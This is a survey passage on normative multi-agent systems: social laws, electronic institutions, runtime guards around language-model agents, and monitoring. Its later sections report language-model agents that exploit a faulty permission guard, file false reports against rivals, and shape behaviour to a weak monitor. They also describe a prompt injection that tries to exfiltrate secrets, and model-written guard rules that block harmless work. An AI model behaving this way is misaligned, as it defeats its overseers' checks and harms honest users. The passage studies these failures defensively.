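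| 5 | waiting | waiting | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 6 |
| 6 | waiting | inside | 3, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 6 | 3 |
| 7 | inside | waiting | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 7 | 1 |
| 8 | inside | inside | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both cars start away, in state 0. Without rules, the safety formula A□¬(both inside) is false, because the cars can go from state 0 to 5 and then to 8, where both are inside. Only three steps lead into a collision from another state, one each from states 5, 6 and 7, and deleting them would make the formula true.

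Neither car could follow that rule in state 5, because it forbids the two cars to enter together but does not specify which should wait. The law that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss gives each car its own restriction. The eastbound car must not move in states 5 and 6, and the westbound car must not move in state 7. This deletes six steps, three of which were harmless. In state 6, for example, the eastbound car could safely enter as the westbound car leaves, but it cannot know that the other car is about to leave. Every state still has at least one outgoing step, and the safety formula is now true.

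The next check is whether either car can be stuck for ever. The formula A□(waiting → E◇inside) is true for both cars, so a waiting car always has some possible future in which it gets in. From state 5, for example, the eastbound car can get in through states 6, 3 and 4. But the stronger formula A□(waiting → A◇inside), which requires a waiting car to get in whatever happens, is false, because in state 6 the westbound car can stay in the crossing indefinitely without breaking a rule. The requirement that every state keep an outgoing step doesn't prevent this, since staying put counts as a step. Atkinson and Bench-Capon notice this gap and assume that a train will leave the tunnel as soon as it can.

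Two more rules ensure that neither car is blocked for ever. A car inside must leave at the next step, and a waiting car must enter as soon as the safety rules let it. The last column of the table shows what remains. The eastbound car now waits at most three steps (5, 6, 3, then in) and the westbound car at most two (7, 1, then in), so the stronger formula is true for both. The proof assumes that a car can always move when it has to, so a car that stalls in the crossing still blocks it.

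### When some agents disobey

Deleting every forbidden step assumes that every agent obeys. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) drops that assumption by deleting only the forbidden steps of the agents that comply. A group of agents is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the others do. A group is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply. The resilience of the rules is the largest number k such that the objective still holds when any k agents disobey.

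For the junction with both sets of rules, the eastbound car is sufficient to prevent collisions, even if the westbound car ignores every rule. The eastbound car gives way in states 5 and 6, and in state 7 it leaves before both cars can be inside together. It is also necessary, because both cars may enter if it disobeys in state 5. The rules always make the eastbound car give way, so safety depends entirely on that car and resilience is zero.

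Ågotnes and colleagues give a larger example in which four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it on their next turn, and the objective is that everyone keeps getting what they need. Both a and b must comply, since either could keep the only printer. At least one of c and d must also comply, or they could keep both scanners. The rule still works if only c or only d disobeys, but its resilience is zero because it fails if a disobeys. If a goes home, it is enough for any two of the remaining three to comply, and resilience rises to one. A second printer would have the same effect, so buying equipment can sometimes improve robustness more than rewriting the rule.

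Testing whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so it is about as hard as finding a useful law. The test is quick for objectives that must hold in every possible future, such as avoiding collisions, because having more agents comply can never make those objectives fail.

### When obeying pays

Tennenholtz (1998) observed that the theory of social laws assumes that agents obey them, although agents built by different designers might find some laws irrational to follow. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and calls relaxing it an urgent problem.

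In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes and colleagues treat obedience as a choice each agent makes before the system starts. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and its utility is the rank of the highest goal the system guarantees. Its pay-off from a set of rules is the change in that rank. In their example, two agents share one resource, and whoever has it can keep it or hand it over. Each wants it as much of the time as possible. The rule requires the holder to hand it over at the next step.

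| Pay-offs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents do better if both comply than if neither does. But an agent that expects the other to comply gets 3 by defecting and 2 by complying, so universal compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Ågotnes and colleagues call a set of rules a Nash implementation if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. Checking whether a given set of rules is a Nash implementation is quick, but deciding whether a system has one is NP-complete, even with two agents. A designer who can't find such rules may be able to change the pay-offs with sanctions.

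The rule for two waiting cars is easier to sustain. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider selfish agents that value their safety above their progress. Without a rule, such a car in state 5 has a reason to enter but decides against it because the other car may enter too. If both reason this way, neither moves. Once both know that the westbound car goes first, the eastbound car expects the other to enter and has a selfish reason to wait. A rule probably needs less enforcement if it mainly helps agents predict each other than if it requires them to give up something they want.

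### Rules with a memory

The rules so far forbid the same steps whenever a state recurs, so the eastbound car always gives way in state 5. For the cars to take turns, the rules would have to depend on which car went first last time.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, add this kind of memory. Their dynamic normative system has a set of normative states, a function that specifies which actions are forbidden in each combination of physical and normative state, and another that updates the normative state as the system runs. They prove that some objectives can't be met without this memory. Suppose a producer makes one item at a time and two customers keep asking for it at the same moment. A rule without memory can either forbid serving one of them, which shuts that customer out permanently, or forbid neither, which lets the producer favour one customer forever.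 A counter that records whose turn is next solves the problem.

Suitable rules are harder to find when the rules have memory. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, compared with NP-complete for rules without memory, and the number of normative states grows exponentially in the worst case.

It also makes things harder for newcomers, who can see what the other agents do but not the normative state. Huang and colleagues describe a new customer who knows the producer serves customers either in a fixed rotation or from a queue. Both methods can produce the same observations, so the customer may never find out which one the producer uses. If the customer can cancel a request and ask again, it can find out by changing its place in the queue.

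### Situations the designer did not foresee

Even dynamic rules change only in ways that the designer wrote down in advance. The standard objection to all design-time rules is that nobody can foresee every situation in an open system, where unfamiliar agents come and go. For example, a cyclist who cuts diagonally across the crossing appears in none of the nine states, so the proof that the cars never collide does not cover the cyclist. Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves noted that designing laws in advance is sometimes infeasible because the makeup of the agents is unknown or changes over time, and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Eduardo Alonso objects instead that social laws restrict agents too much.

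One reply is to word the rules broadly. Bădică and colleagues regard instructions such as "never cause harm" as effectively social laws for language-model agents. Such instructions would cover the cyclist, but they are too vague to check with a transition system.

Another reply is to automate the design, so that new rules take little effort to produce. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, automated the checking by translating the question of whether a proposed law is good into a classical planning problem, which existing software can solve. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, then automated the search for a law. Their program works through possible laws, using the results of the check to recognise one that succeeds and to decide where to look next. With such a tool, the junction's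 designer could add cyclists to the model and run the search again.

This answers only part of the objection. Synthesis makes it easier to respond to a new situation, but someone still has to notice the situation and describe it, because the program can't forbid a step that is missing from its model. Violations may help people notice. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that sorts disobedience by type before responding. The institution sanctions some violations but also logs them as signals that the rules may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but gives them no say in reform. If cars kept breaking the rule for state 5 to avoid cyclists, the log would give the designer a reason to revise the model.

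## Institutions that block forbidden actions

Regimentation blocks forbidden actions, so unlike social laws, it does not depend on enough agents obeying the rules. In the early 2000s, researchers built software that regiments auctions, and since 2025 others have built similar guards around language-model agents.

### One message in an auction

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) describe AMELI, a program that runs an electronic institution from a specification. The designer draws the institution in a graphical editor, ISLANDER, which saves it as a file. AMELI loads the file and applies its rules to whichever agents join, so the designer can change the rules by loading a new file. Agents can come from any manufacturer and use any programming language, as long as they can open a communication channel.

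The example is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. ISLANDER divides it into scenes, which are activities with their own protocols. A trader first enters a meeting room, where a trade manager matches traders who want to deal in the same commodity. When there are enough traders, the manager opens a trading room, which each trader enters as either a buyer or a seller. These roles determine which messages an agent may send and where it may go next.

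Agents move between scenes through permitted transitions. Some transitions let an agent choose where to go, while others make agents wait for each other before they move on. The designer can set how many agents of each role a scene needs and at which points they may leave, for example to stop buyers from leaving mid-round.

The protocol of a scene is a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each arrow is labelled with either a time limit or a type of message that moves the conversation to another state. An arrow can also have a condition that depends on earlier messages. For example, once all the bids and offers are in, a condition can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer.

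In a run that Esteva and colleagues show, a buyer called BIGWire tries to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. AMELI handles it as follows:

1. BIGWire sends the message to its governor, a program that AMELI assigns to each agent. BIGWire has no other way to communicate with the institution.
2. The governor forwards the message to the scene manager, the program that runs this trading room.
3. The scene manager looks for an arrow that leaves the current state and matches the message, and tests the arrow's conditions.
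4. The demand breaks a condition, presumably that the quantity must be positive, so the scene manager rejects it. The governor tells BIGWire that the action failed, and the other traders never receive the message.

If BIGWire had asked for ten units, the scene manager would have moved the conversation to its next state and stored the quantity and price for use in later conditions. It would then have sent the message to the recipients' governors, which would have passed it on to their agents.

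AMELI treats obligations differently from prohibitions. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor can add a duty to pay to the buyer's list of pending obligations, but it cannot make the buyer pay. The governor deletes the duty once the buyer has paid.

*Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) applies model checking to ISLANDER so that a designer can look for faults in the specification before any agent joins.

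ISLANDER describes an institution mainly through its conversations, while organisational models start from the jobs agents have to do. MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002, has three parts. The first lists the roles and groups and the links between them, such as who has authority over whom. The second breaks shared goals into smaller ones and bundles these into missions, and the third specifies which roles must or may take on which missions. An auctioneer might have to take on the mission of closing each sale. In OperA, from Virginia Dignum's 2004 thesis, an agent takes up a role by agreeing to a contract that specifies how it will play that role. OperA can describe a scene by the results it must reach, which leaves agents some freedom in how they reach them.

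### A water right sold twice

In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues used ISLANDER and AMELI to build mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. They found that the software could not block some of the most important violations.

National rules in mWater allow a farmer to draw water only with a right to it or an agreement that transfers such a right. The parties must register every transfer within fifteen days and wait for the basin authority to approve it. Under the local rules, however, the parties choose whether to start this process.

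Suppose farmer A sells a water right to farmer B for May to August, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to farmer C for July to October. C registers this sale, and the authority approves it because the institution has no record of the first. In July C tries to draw the water, but there is none because B is already using it.

AMELI handled every message in this story correctly. It could not make A and B register, because the platform cannot force an agent to enter a scene. It also could not stop B from drawing water, because B can open a sluice without sending a message to a governor. According to Criado and colleagues, such double sales happen in Spain, where nobody can monitor all the negotiations between water users.

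Their remedy is to let C file a grievance. The parties can negotiate or go to binding arbitration, where a jury hears both sides. B claims a right to the water and shows the jury its agreement with A. The jury finds that A and B both failed to register their sale and that A sold the same right twice, and it sanctions them both. The software could not block the double sale, so it enforces the rule afterwards through sanctions. Enforcement depends on someone noticing a harm and complaining, so in a wet year the double sale might never come to light. The institution must also be able to identify everyone involved, which rules out anonymous agents. Criado and colleagues think the grievance procedure still needs methods for arbitration, trust and argument before anyone can rely on it.

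A stricter design could register every sale automatically, which would block the second one. But A could still pump water that now belonged to B. Filtering commands also cannot control the water level, just as it cannot control the temperature in Ghoroghi's overheated room, so a drought could leave C without water even if the software controlled every pump and nobody broke a rule.

King's objection that regimentation makes no allowance for emergencies applies here too. If software controlled the sluices, a farmer with no right to water could not get it even to put out a fire. Criado and colleagues note that agents sometimes break rules to make the organisation work better, and blocking prevents these violations as well as fraudulent ones. They describe other platforms that mix the two methods. In ORA4MAS, for example, agents reach the organisation through software objects that block some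 violations and only detect others, which agents then judge how to handle.

### Guards around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as cancel a reservation. A guard can check each call before the software executes it, much as AMELI checks each message.

Developers often put a company's policy in the model's instructions (the prompt) and rely on the model to follow it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this approach on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. The simulated airline's software will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message.

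Reddy and colleagues then added four hand-written guards, one of which blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance rules allow it. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the experiment. The guards also seemed to help GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment.

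*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such guards. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement, much like the trigger, condition and actions of a BDI plan. In the paper's banking example, a transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. The agent can therefore send money to the user's son Bob without asking, but must ask before sending it to a new colleague who is also called Bob. A rule can also stop the action, replace it with another, or make the model reconsider.

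Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. Without rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as tasks that could break things. With rules it carried out none, though it also completed slightly fewer of the safe tasks. A driving agent obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules caught over 90% of the risky programs. They also flagged some harmless ones, and people who inspected the 333 flagged programs let 58 of them run. Each check took a few milliseconds. The researchers wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the results are better evidence about known hazards than about unforeseen ones.

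### Checks that use the history

Whether a call is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. A new call goes through only if adding it to the calls so far gives the beginning of a permitted sequence. Such a policy is close to the protocol of a scene in ISLANDER.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a guard that tracks what may have influenced each action. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email out company secrets, then opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. FORGE blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Dependence carries over from step to step, so the email still counts as depending on untrusted input even if the agent first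 summarised the document and passed the summary to another agent. FORGE doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack, but it must intercept every action and have an accurate record of what depended on what.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further and proved that their guard applies its rules correctly. It decides as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no ban holds) ∧ (no check ran into an error)

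The last condition means that missing data leads to a refusal. Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite for their guards, which let a call through if the guard crashes. A software fault therefore doesn't block customers, but it can let a forbidden call through.

LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of events, so an agent cannot satisfy the rule "the customer must confirm" by asserting that the customer has confirmed. The proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, shows that LeanGuard allows a call only if the formal rules allow it. It does not show that the formal rules match the written policy. Sankar and colleagues translated the policy into those rules with help from a language model and corrected the translation by hand.

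### Translating the policy

Many faults arise in translating written policies into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model do this translation for a guard. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could get started. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's terms, this law isn't useful, because it leaves the agent no lawful way to reach its goal. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

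Yu and colleagues built a compiler that finds such faults by comparing each rule with a description of the available tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for a retailer. Some bad rules pass this test, so the team also ran the rules on recorded conversations. In one trial domain, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 96% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had ended successfully.

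The table shows what the guards achieved. The studies used different models and measures, so the rows are not comparable. Yu and colleagues report the result for FORGE.

| Guard | Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | airline tasks completed | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | safe household tasks completed | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | trials passed on six selected tasks | 52 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
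| Yu and colleagues | airline changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | retail changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 |
| Sankar and colleagues | customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |

Sankar and colleagues counted violations using the same formal rules that LeanGuard enforces, which makes its result of zero violations less impressive. They also had a language model judge the conversations against the written policy, and it found violations in 9.7% of them without the guard and 6.5% with it. Some of those judgements were mistaken, and others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

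An overall improvement can also hide a bad rule. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the guard on cancellations was right all 161 times it refused a call and produced almost all of the gain. Another of the four guards was right only 5% of the time.

Many of the AgentSpec rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote were too crude. Given a vague instruction about avoiding unsafe pouring, it banned the household robot from pouring anything, even water onto a plant. Its driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. o1 also missed dangers, such as heating a kettle full of wine. Wang and colleagues say that the robot rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but they also describe this figure as precision. They give a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed nearly three in ten risky cases.

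### The price of a refusal

A guard can look safe because it allows very little. In a further test, Sankar and colleagues attacked agents with malicious instructions while a guard let the agents read records but not change anything. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the guard was just as effective against attacks, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. How much a guard interferes with legitimate tasks therefore depends heavily on whether honest users need the actions it blocks.

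Yu and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated bank, where their guard cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero. Its policy allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. This stopped transfers to the attacker's account but also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

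Like the farmers' sluices, LeanGuard can block only what passes through it, which excludes harm done without a tool call. In customer service and travel, attacks that worked through the text of the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of the episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

An agent also needs to know what to do after a refusal. When LeanGuard told agents which rule they had broken and suggested a remedy, they later carried out 9.1% of the refused actions lawfully, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement in which agents that believed false information made about nine hundred futile attempts per run. The institution refused all 5,455 invalid attempts, which kept its records correct, but the agents wasted a great deal of effort. None of these agents was trying to get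 around the rules.

### The POLIS study

An institution may also have to govern what agents pass to each other. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes "governance graphs" that specify who can act, what others can observe and which actions carry a cost. A companion paper applies them to pricing agents in a simulated Cournot market. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), part of a research programme called POLIS, directly compares prompts and guards in a study of 5,280 episodes, 2,304 of them in the main experiment.

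In the main experiment, a language model plans a task for an organisation, Alpha. The task involves a confidential file, and the model can give the work to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The model may not send the file to Beta unless Alpha approves or the model first removes the sensitive content in an authorised way. Sending the work to Beta earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping it inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the version, and the lower values increase the incentive to break the rule. The model can take at most six actions, and it can try something else after a refusal.

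Six business settings, four levels of temptation and four types of scenario make 96 cases. Running four models on every case gives 384 episodes for each of the six treatments.

| Treatment | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt stating the rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt plus the original permission | 7 | 359 |
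| Guard that reads local permissions | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that reads the original authority | 0 | 367 |

Without an institution, violations rose from none at the lowest level of temptation to 20.8% of episodes at the highest. When the detailed prompt told the model that ordinary changes to the file do not lift the restriction, the model never attempted a violation. Models that also saw the original permission did slightly worse, which suggests that the effect of adding to a prompt is hard to predict.

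The guard that read the original authority also had no violations, in this case because it blocked every prohibited action the models attempted. They made such attempts in 51 episodes. In 44 of those, the model went on to finish the task lawfully, probably because it kept control after a refusal and had a lawful alternative.

The other guard failed because it relied on a local record of permissions that could change during the task while the original restriction stayed in force. All 22 violations occurred in the 96 episodes designed to expose this weakness. X built the weakness in deliberately, so the finding is that some models used it without being told to look for a loophole. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none. The models in the treatment were told which record the guard checked, and they might have found the weakness less often without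 that information.

The table isn't a clean test of whether a good prompt beats a guard, because the detailed prompt explained that changes to the file leave the restriction in place, and the instructions that came with the local guard did not. When the study reworded the tasks in equivalent ways, violations rose to 1.7% of episodes with the detailed prompt but stayed at zero with the guard that read the original authority. Even zero violations in 384 episodes are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

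The four models in the main experiment were mostly small. A follow-up tested three larger models on the most tempting cases and again found no violations with the detailed prompt or the guard that read the original authority. But with the local guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in a quarter of its episodes, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer behind a faulty guard.

The environment was scripted and offered only a short list of actions. Only the planning agent was a language model, and handing the work to a suitable specialist ended the episode, so the main experiment provides little evidence about how several models would interact. The tasks were short enough that the model calls for the whole study cost about three dollars.

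In a separate experiment of 960 episodes, four models acted at once and shared 100 units of computing power. Each requested an amount for its own task. In two versions the system capped requests at 30 units, but the models could see the cap in only one. Among models that needed less than 30 and were working for the common good, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 to 16 in 256 when the cap was visible. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero.

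## Detecting violations with incomplete information

Enforcement works only if someone finds out about violations, as farmer C did when there was no water to draw. An institution can use its own monitors or rely on reports from other agents, but either may give it too little information to tell whether an agent broke a rule.

### What a camera can rule out

Suppose a camera at the junction's entry line records which car enters and when, but not when it leaves. If a car's reserved time runs out at moment 5, the footage looks the same whether the car leaves at moment 4 or moment 6, so nobody can tell from it whether the car overstayed. A second camera at the exit would record the difference. The entry camera is enough to detect cars entering without a reservation, as long as it can read number plates and someone compares them with the manager's list.

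In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) define a monitor as a function m that maps each run r to the set of runs the monitor cannot rule out when r occurs. A run is one complete history of the system, like a trajectory in Tomic and colleagues' formalism, and a norm is again the set of runs that comply. The monitor detects a violation only if every run in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance only if every run in m(r) obeys it. If m(r) contains both kinds, as it does for the late car, the monitor gives no verdict.

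A monitor is sufficient for a norm if it detects every violation and never reports one that didn't happen. False reports are impossible if the candidate runs m(r) always include the real run, because one compliant candidate is enough to prevent a verdict of violation. A camera that records events that never happened does not have this guarantee.

In Bulling and colleagues' main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the stretch together. One monitor checks whether the left car gets past the stretch before the right car does, which can happen only if someone broke the rule. But it misses a run in which both cars drive onto the stretch together and leave it at the same moment. Three other monitors are sufficient when combined. Each checks for one of the unlawful ways the left car can drive on: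 while the right car waits, while the right car is on the stretch, or as the right car drives on too.

Combining monitors means pooling their observations, so a run remains possible only if no monitor rules it out. Pooling only their verdicts would settle fewer cases. For example, if a rule requires exactly one of two waiting cars to move, footage of one car is never enough to tell whether they complied, because the answer also depends on the other car. With a separate camera on each car, neither camera's footage is enough for a verdict, but the combined footage is enough in every case.

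A designer can test whether a set of monitors is sufficient before installing them. The test is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as model checking for the same temporal logic, and known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking whether some combination of the available monitors is sufficient is also PSPACE-complete.

### Replacing the rule with one the monitor can check

If better monitors are too expensive, the designer can change the rule instead. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, treat a monitor as a fixed set of yes-or-no tests on the current state. In their example, cars on a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the speed camera only detects whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish 60 from 70. The best rule this camera can enforce is a ban on driving at 80. Anyone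 who breaks the new rule has also broken the old one, so no lawful driver is fined, but drivers at 70 go unpunished.

Their general method applies to rules with a condition c that activates the rule, a required or forbidden state φ, and a deadline d. For any statement φ, let φ⁻ be the broadest statement the monitor can check that guarantees φ, and let φ⁺ be the narrowest statement it can check that φ guarantees. If φ is "the car is doing 70 or 80", φ⁻ is "the car is doing more than 70". The replacements are

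obligation (c, φ, d) → (c⁻, φ⁺, d⁻)

prohibition (c, φ, d) → (c⁻, φ⁻, d⁺)

These replacement rules settle every doubt in the agent's favour. A rule takes effect only when its condition certainly holds. An obligation counts as met if the agent may have met it, and it is overdue only when the deadline has certainly passed. A prohibition covers only what is certainly forbidden, and it ends as soon as its deadline may have passed. Alechina and colleagues prove that any other replacement that never punishes lawful behaviour misses at least as many violations. Computing the replacement can take exponential time, and they give evidence that no method could avoid this in general.

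Even the best replacement norm may be useless. If the junction has only an entry camera, the camera cannot show whether a car has cleared the junction after entering, so the obligation to clear always counts as met and no car is ever recorded as late. The designer may also have to choose between monitors. On a motorway, the choice could be between a few accurate cameras that enforce the true speed limit in a few places and many cheaper, less accurate ones that enforce a higher limit almost everywhere.

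Agents that know what the monitor can check may adjust their behavior to it. Alechina and colleagues note that agents need to know which rules are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. A driver who learns about the camera's weakness has a reason to drive at 70. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge the feedback, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, which a lecturer could supply without helping the student.

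A monitor can sometimes infer actions it didn't observe. If one camera records a car waiting on the near side of a junction and another later records it on the far side, the car must have crossed in between. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* presents algorithms that reconstruct unobserved actions in this way, and in simulations they noticeably increased the number of violations detected. The algorithms can't detect that a car left late if nothing recorded afterwards depends on when it left.

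### Paying agents to check each other

Other agents may observe things that the institution's monitors miss, but checking takes effort. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern et al., 2016) describes a way to reward agents for checking posts on a website. An agent pays one token to publish a post, and tokens have value only because agents need them for this. A volunteer checks the post and earns tokens only if it finds a violation, in which case the system discards the post.

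If violations are accidents that occur with probability b, a reward of 1/b tokens gives the volunteer one token per check on average. With enough patient agents, there is then an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and catch every violation.

Volunteers who are rewarded for catching violations cannot enforce rules perfectly if agents break them on purpose. If every violation were caught, nobody would attempt one, so the volunteers would never earn a reward and would stop checking. Agents would then benefit from breaking the rules again.

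The system can still make violations arbitrarily rare. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post that gets through is worth κ, where κ is greater than 1. The system has volunteers check each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, so a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. If κ is 4, volunteers check three posts in four. The system also sets a tolerable rate of violations, such as one post in a hundred, and pays volunteers a hundred tokens for each violation they find. It has posts checked more often if violations exceed that rate and less often if they fall below it. Because the reward depends on finding violations, the scheme needs a few of them to keep the volunteers interested.

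Agents can leave such a website and return under another name, which makes fines hard to collect. Newcomers therefore start with no tokens, so an agent that has run out gains nothing by rejoining. The scheme also assumes that a volunteer can prove a violation with evidence that anyone can check in negligible time. This rules out false reports, but the scheme would not work for a rule against misleading advertising, because people can disagree about whether a post is misleading.

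### False reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when language-model agents can report each other and some of them lie. They built three simulated settings:

- In the marketing setting, up to 64 agents advertise products, and simulated users vote for the posts they prefer.
- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answer the same request, and simulated users pick the better answer.
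- In the fishing setting, up to 20 agents take fish from a shared lake, where the stock regrows but can collapse.

Each setting has written norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent can report another, and agents earn nothing after the system removes them.

Half the agents in each simulation were non-compliant, and Ye and Steinhardt produced them in four ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They gave others one of three prompts. The first told them to win at all costs, the second also hinted at getting rivals removed, and the third explicitly told them to use reports to do so. Combining the three settings with the four kinds of non-compliant agent gave twelve conditions. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the results are averages over eight random seeds.

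At first, any report removed its target. With the specially trained agents, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot settings. One marketing agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition", though nobody had trained or prompted it to misuse reports. In the fishing setting, these agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the settings differ because removing any rival helps a marketer, while a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

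### Four repairs

Ye and Steinhardt first had a small language model check each report against the target's last three rounds of actions. The system removed the target only if the checker found a clear violation. This protected many compliant agents, but every report required a check, and an agent whose report failed the check could file another.

They then removed agents whose reports were rejected. This deters false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. The checker also makes mistakes, so an agent can be removed for an accurate report.

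The next version gives each agent a reputation based on its record:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker accepted, and f is the number it rejected. The starting values α = 2 and β = 1 give a new agent a reputation of 2/3, as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the checker checks the case only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with one report, while a less trusted agent needs further reports. A false report reduces the reporter's influence but never removes the reporter.

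An agent can exploit this formula by filing two valid reports for every false one. That keeps its reputation at exactly 2/3, so each of its false reports still triggers a check and has some chance of fooling the checker. Multiplying f by a penalty factor k makes this harder, but an agent that mixes true and false reports still settles at a stable reputation. The final version therefore makes each false report cost more than the one before:

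ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose an agent has three valid and three false reports, and k is 3. Under equal weighting, its reputation is (2 + 3) / (2 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 5/9. With the fixed penalty factor, the false reports count as nine, which gives 5/15, or 1/3. Under escalation, they count as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18, which gives 5/24. The table shows what happens if the agent continues the same way.

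| Weighting | 3 valid, 3 false | 30 valid, 30 false | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fixed factor of 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Escalating | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |

After three reports of each kind, two more reports from this agent would trigger a check under equal weighting, and four would under escalation. Escalation also limits how often an agent can lie while keeping its reputation at 2/3 or above. In 300 reports, the agent could file 100 false ones under equal weighting, 42 with the fixed factor and 9 under escalation.

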